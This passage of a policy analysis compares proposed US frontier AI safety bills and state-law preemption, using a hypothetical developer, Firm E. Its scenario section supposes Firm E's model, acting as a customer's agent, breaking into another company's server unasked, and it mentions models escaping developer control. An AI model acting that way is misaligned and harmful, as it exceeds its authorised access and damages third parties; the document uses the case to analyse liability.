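A hypothetical company, Firm E, illustrates how the proposals differ. For the past three years, it has spent $2 billion a year on AI development and had annual revenue of $300 million. It now plans to train its first frontier model, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and sell access to it. Under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, Firm E would owe only the lighter duties because its revenue is below $500 million.

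### From a revenue test to a spending test

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its binding safety duties fell on developers that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and made the most powerful models. The draft would have required them to publish a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months. E would have owed none of these duties. The transparency and auditing duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

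The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, then sorts developers into tiers by how much they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

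| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire a compliance auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
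| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate |

E has spent $6 billion and earned $900 million over the 36 months, so it would be a large frontier developer once it started training. To reach the top tier, its annual spending would have to average at least $3.33 billion and its annual revenue more than $1.67 billion.

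The new test can cover a well-funded laboratory years before it has large sales. It also makes the regulated class harder to leave. If E stopped all its research tomorrow, its spending over the previous 36 months would stay at or above $1 billion for another 30 months. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a company could leave after one calendar year. The bill settles the accounting problem with chips that last several years by counting AI development spending when a company pays or owes the money, regardless of how its accounts spread the cost.

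But a company must exceed both figures to move up a tier. Firm B, which spent $1.5 billion on research and earned nothing, would stay in the lowest tier. So would a laboratory that spent $20 billion on models it used only in-house, unless its affiliates had revenue. The revenue figure exempts few companies that sell anything, since $50 million over three years is a thirtieth of the June draft's annual figure, but it still exempts the companies whose work outsiders are least likely to see.

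Anthropic's proposed trigger avoids this problem. The company has shared a draft bill with members of Congress, based on a framework it published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Both B and E would probably qualify through their spending.

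The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier is stricter than California's or New York's in one respect. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas those states impose civil penalties only on large developers.

However, the bill does nothing about Firm C's distilled model, and officials could not change that by regulation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

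### Audits and emergency orders

An auditor would check each year whether E had followed its own framework. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would have officials set minimum requirements for frameworks, so E could not protect itself by promising very little.

At the top tier, the outside assessor would have the harder task of judging whether the precautions are good enough. Under the bill, the model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test differs from the Hand formula, which considers each precaution separately. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $50 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $10 billion, and a $1 million filter would halve the harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the filter, but a court applying the Hand formula would find it negligent to omit the filter. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by requiring cheap, effective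 precautions in the minimum standards.

A very large developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it had responded, or planned to respond, to any recommendations. The assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill sets penalties for refusing an assessment, withholding records or failing to report, but none specifically for rejecting a recommendation. Regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. Otherwise, if the assessor found a serious but not imminent danger, officials would rely mostly on publicity.

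Fathom (2026), which sponsored California's SB 813, supports the federal bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Fathom has promoted independent verification for years, so its support for that part of the bill is less informative than its criticism, which identifies a real gap between finding a problem and having the power to correct it.

The bill would also protect licensed assessors, but not developers, from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless the assessor's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, many organisations might refuse to do assessments because one mistake could bankrupt them. Officials could still revoke a careless assessor's licence, but victims would lose a possible source of compensation if the developer could not pay.

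Any frontier developer could receive an emergency order, regardless of its spending. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The first order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. E could request a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If E requested a hearing on day 1 and the decision came on day 31, the order would lapse seven days later, on day 38, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

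An order would normally cover later models that E distilled from the suspended one. It would bind E's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and worked with E to get around it. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. The definition of a frontier model covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, E's model would not qualify until halfway through its training run, so the Secretary might be unable to stop the first half.

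### Approval before release

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of a second proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A third, the MONITOR Act, comes from Senator Adam Schiff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Its comparison gives no compute or spending threshold for SAFE or MONITOR, so the rest of this example assumes that both cover E.

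MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the assessments. E would have to wait until officials agreed, whereas the July FRONTIER text would let E release its model unless the Secretary acted in time. The difference matters most if E wants to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them once they are public.

Waiting for approval costs a developer sales even if the regulator says yes. Suppose E's new model would bring in another $300 million a year and approval took 60 days. E would lose about $50 million in sales. If lost sales are a fair measure of the cost to society, a review that cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by more than one in 2,000 would be worthwhile. An understaffed regulator could take much longer without reviewing the model any better.

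Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would require models to meet federal safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could limit how quickly a company's capabilities or development resources grew. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

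These limits could apply before training. Suppose CAISI allowed a developer to triple the compute of its largest training run each year, and E's largest so far had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. E could use up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP this year and would have to postpone its planned run. Such a limit could delay dangers that arise during training. But E could still make rapid progress through better algorithms, so CAISI would have to measure capabilities as well as compute.

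Hashim and colleagues see delay as SAFE's main weakness. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. The July FRONTIER text has a similar problem. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing assessors, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. If officials used all 180 days and issued a licence immediately afterwards, the top tier's main duty would also begin after about 18 months.

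Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have worked on a bill that reportedly involves a duty of care. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill within a week. Six days later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the three senators' bill among those not formally introduced. The content of a duty of care would be based on conduct, as in SB 1047, but the bill would have to specify which developers owe it and whether injured people could sue.

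Other proposals rely more heavily on one trigger. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan does not define "AI company". It is therefore unclear whether a retailer with a small AI team would need a charter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead propose a capability trigger. They would permanently ban developing or deploying "superintelligence".

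| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published, with the full text still unreleased on November 29 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill | Reported in September, but not introduced by September 16 |
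| Anthropic's bill | Private draft, which leaked in October |
| Jayapal's charter plan | Published framework |

Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Democrats will then control both chambers, but that the states may still act faster than Congress.

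### Firm E's release under each proposal

Suppose E trains its model and releases it through its own online service. A month later, while working as an agent for a customer, the model breaks into another company's server without anyone asking it to and causes $3 million of damage. Suppose also that each proposal in the table is fully in force.

| Proposal | Before training | At release | After the break-in |
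|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | No framework due yet | Publish a report, but no approval needed | Report a loss of control within 72 hours |
| SAFE | Obey any CAISI limits on growth | Pass government tests, which also apply before internal use | Face liability to the other company |
| MONITOR | No duty reported | Obtain approval | Face possible government restrictions if the model is dangerous |
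| Anthropic's draft | Publish a safety plan | Test the model and publish a report | Report the break-in if it counts as a major safety incident |

The first cell for FRONTIER reflects the 90 days a company would have to publish its framework after first becoming a large frontier developer. E would become one only when it started its first frontier training run. If it trained and released the model within 90 days, it would have no framework in force when it trained or released the model, though it would have one for its next model. A legislature could fix this by starting the 90 days when a company plans a large run, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording uses planned spending.

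FRONTIER would also require a new report if E later made a significant change to the model's deployment that called for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples include publishing weights, adding features and letting customers fine-tune the model. The Under Secretary would write the criteria for such changes, whereas SB 53 largely leaves the criteria to large developers. A model with its safeguards removed, like Mythos, is therefore more likely to need its own report under FRONTIER than under SB 53.

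The break-in would not justify an emergency order by itself, since $3 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The Secretary would need evidence that the same model might soon do something much worse. SAFE would help the other company more directly, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, much as Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would. This liability could matter a great deal to a company with purely financial losses, which negligence law rarely covers.

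### The White House accord and current practice

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

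Signing the accord triggers its commitments. E did not sign, so it made no promises. Nvidia, best known for making chips, signed and made the same promises as OpenAI. A signatory that broke a promise would face no penalty under the accord, but a court might treat a specific promise as a voluntary undertaking.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. If so, developers already face a decision trigger that no statute defines. This lets officials respond quickly to a new danger, but developers can't look up which releases need approval, what evidence will satisfy officials or how to appeal.

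The July FRONTIER text would restrict this practice. One section would give the government a clear power to stop dangerous models through an emergency procedure. That procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt, including an informal one.

Schiff rejects reliance on voluntary promises because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors, which makes self-regulation hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Replying to calls for regulation, Trump said that strong rules would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted by WLRN. That is hard to believe of the July FRONTIER Act, because its audits would cost very little compared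 with the $10 billion a company might spend on AI. The objection is more serious for SAFE's growth limits, which could delay a developer's main product.

### Who should be able to stop a model

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

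The best argument for requiring a judge is that a Secretary could otherwise use an emergency order to punish a company that had fallen out with the President, or to help its competitor. Judges can also act within hours when necessary. But a judge would need enough evidence to decide a technical question that even the developer might not understand. FRONTIER's 45-day limit seems a reasonable compromise when the danger is imminent, although a developer with a good case should be able to get to court sooner than the July text allows.

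Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed risk assessments before training and internal deployment, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access". He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors. This rule would apply to a decision about internal use, so it would cover even a model the company never released.

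Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. A ban would also depend on a capability test, which might detect loss of control, the most important result, too late. Limits on growth have a similar measurement problem, but regulators can tighten them gradually as they learn more.

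### What would happen to state laws

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The July FRONTIER text narrowed this preemption but set no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still enforce generally applicable law, so the commuter in the gas attack could still sue for negligence, but she might no longer be able to rely on a breach of SB 53.

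The July text's federal duties apply only to companies that train models above 10^26 operations, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. So Firm C would owe no federal report on its dangerous distilled model, and states could not require one either.

The technology industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure is also of limited use for judging FRONTIER, because FRONTIER would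 leave states free to regulate the businesses that adopt AI.

The cost argument is weaker still for frontier safety, because states have tended to copy one another. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", used the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as California. But some differences, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, add work.

In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. They warned that companies would use it to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Their concern also applies to the July text, since a company could argue that almost any safety rule requires it to disclose or report something. Obernolte and Trahan's savings clauses for consumer protection, children and state purchasing reduce this risk but would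 not prevent lawsuits over what those clauses cover.

The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the President has no authority to eliminate state laws. This is a strong argument against an order that no statute backs, but it doesn't apply to a statute like FRONTIER.

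Trahan's revision would replace the July clause with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE and MONITOR would not override stronger state laws either. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December 4, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

A floor requires someone to decide which law is stronger. Suppose a state gives developers 48 hours to report an incident, but only if someone was hurt, while federal law gives them 72 hours and covers any loss of control. The state's deadline is stricter, but its trigger is narrower. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state's rule, while one that compared each provision might keep the shorter deadline for injuries. Congress could avoid the question by letting states add any duty that developers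 can meet while obeying federal law. Industry would then still face much of the variation between states that it wants to remove, but a state could require Firm C to report on its model without waiting for Congress.
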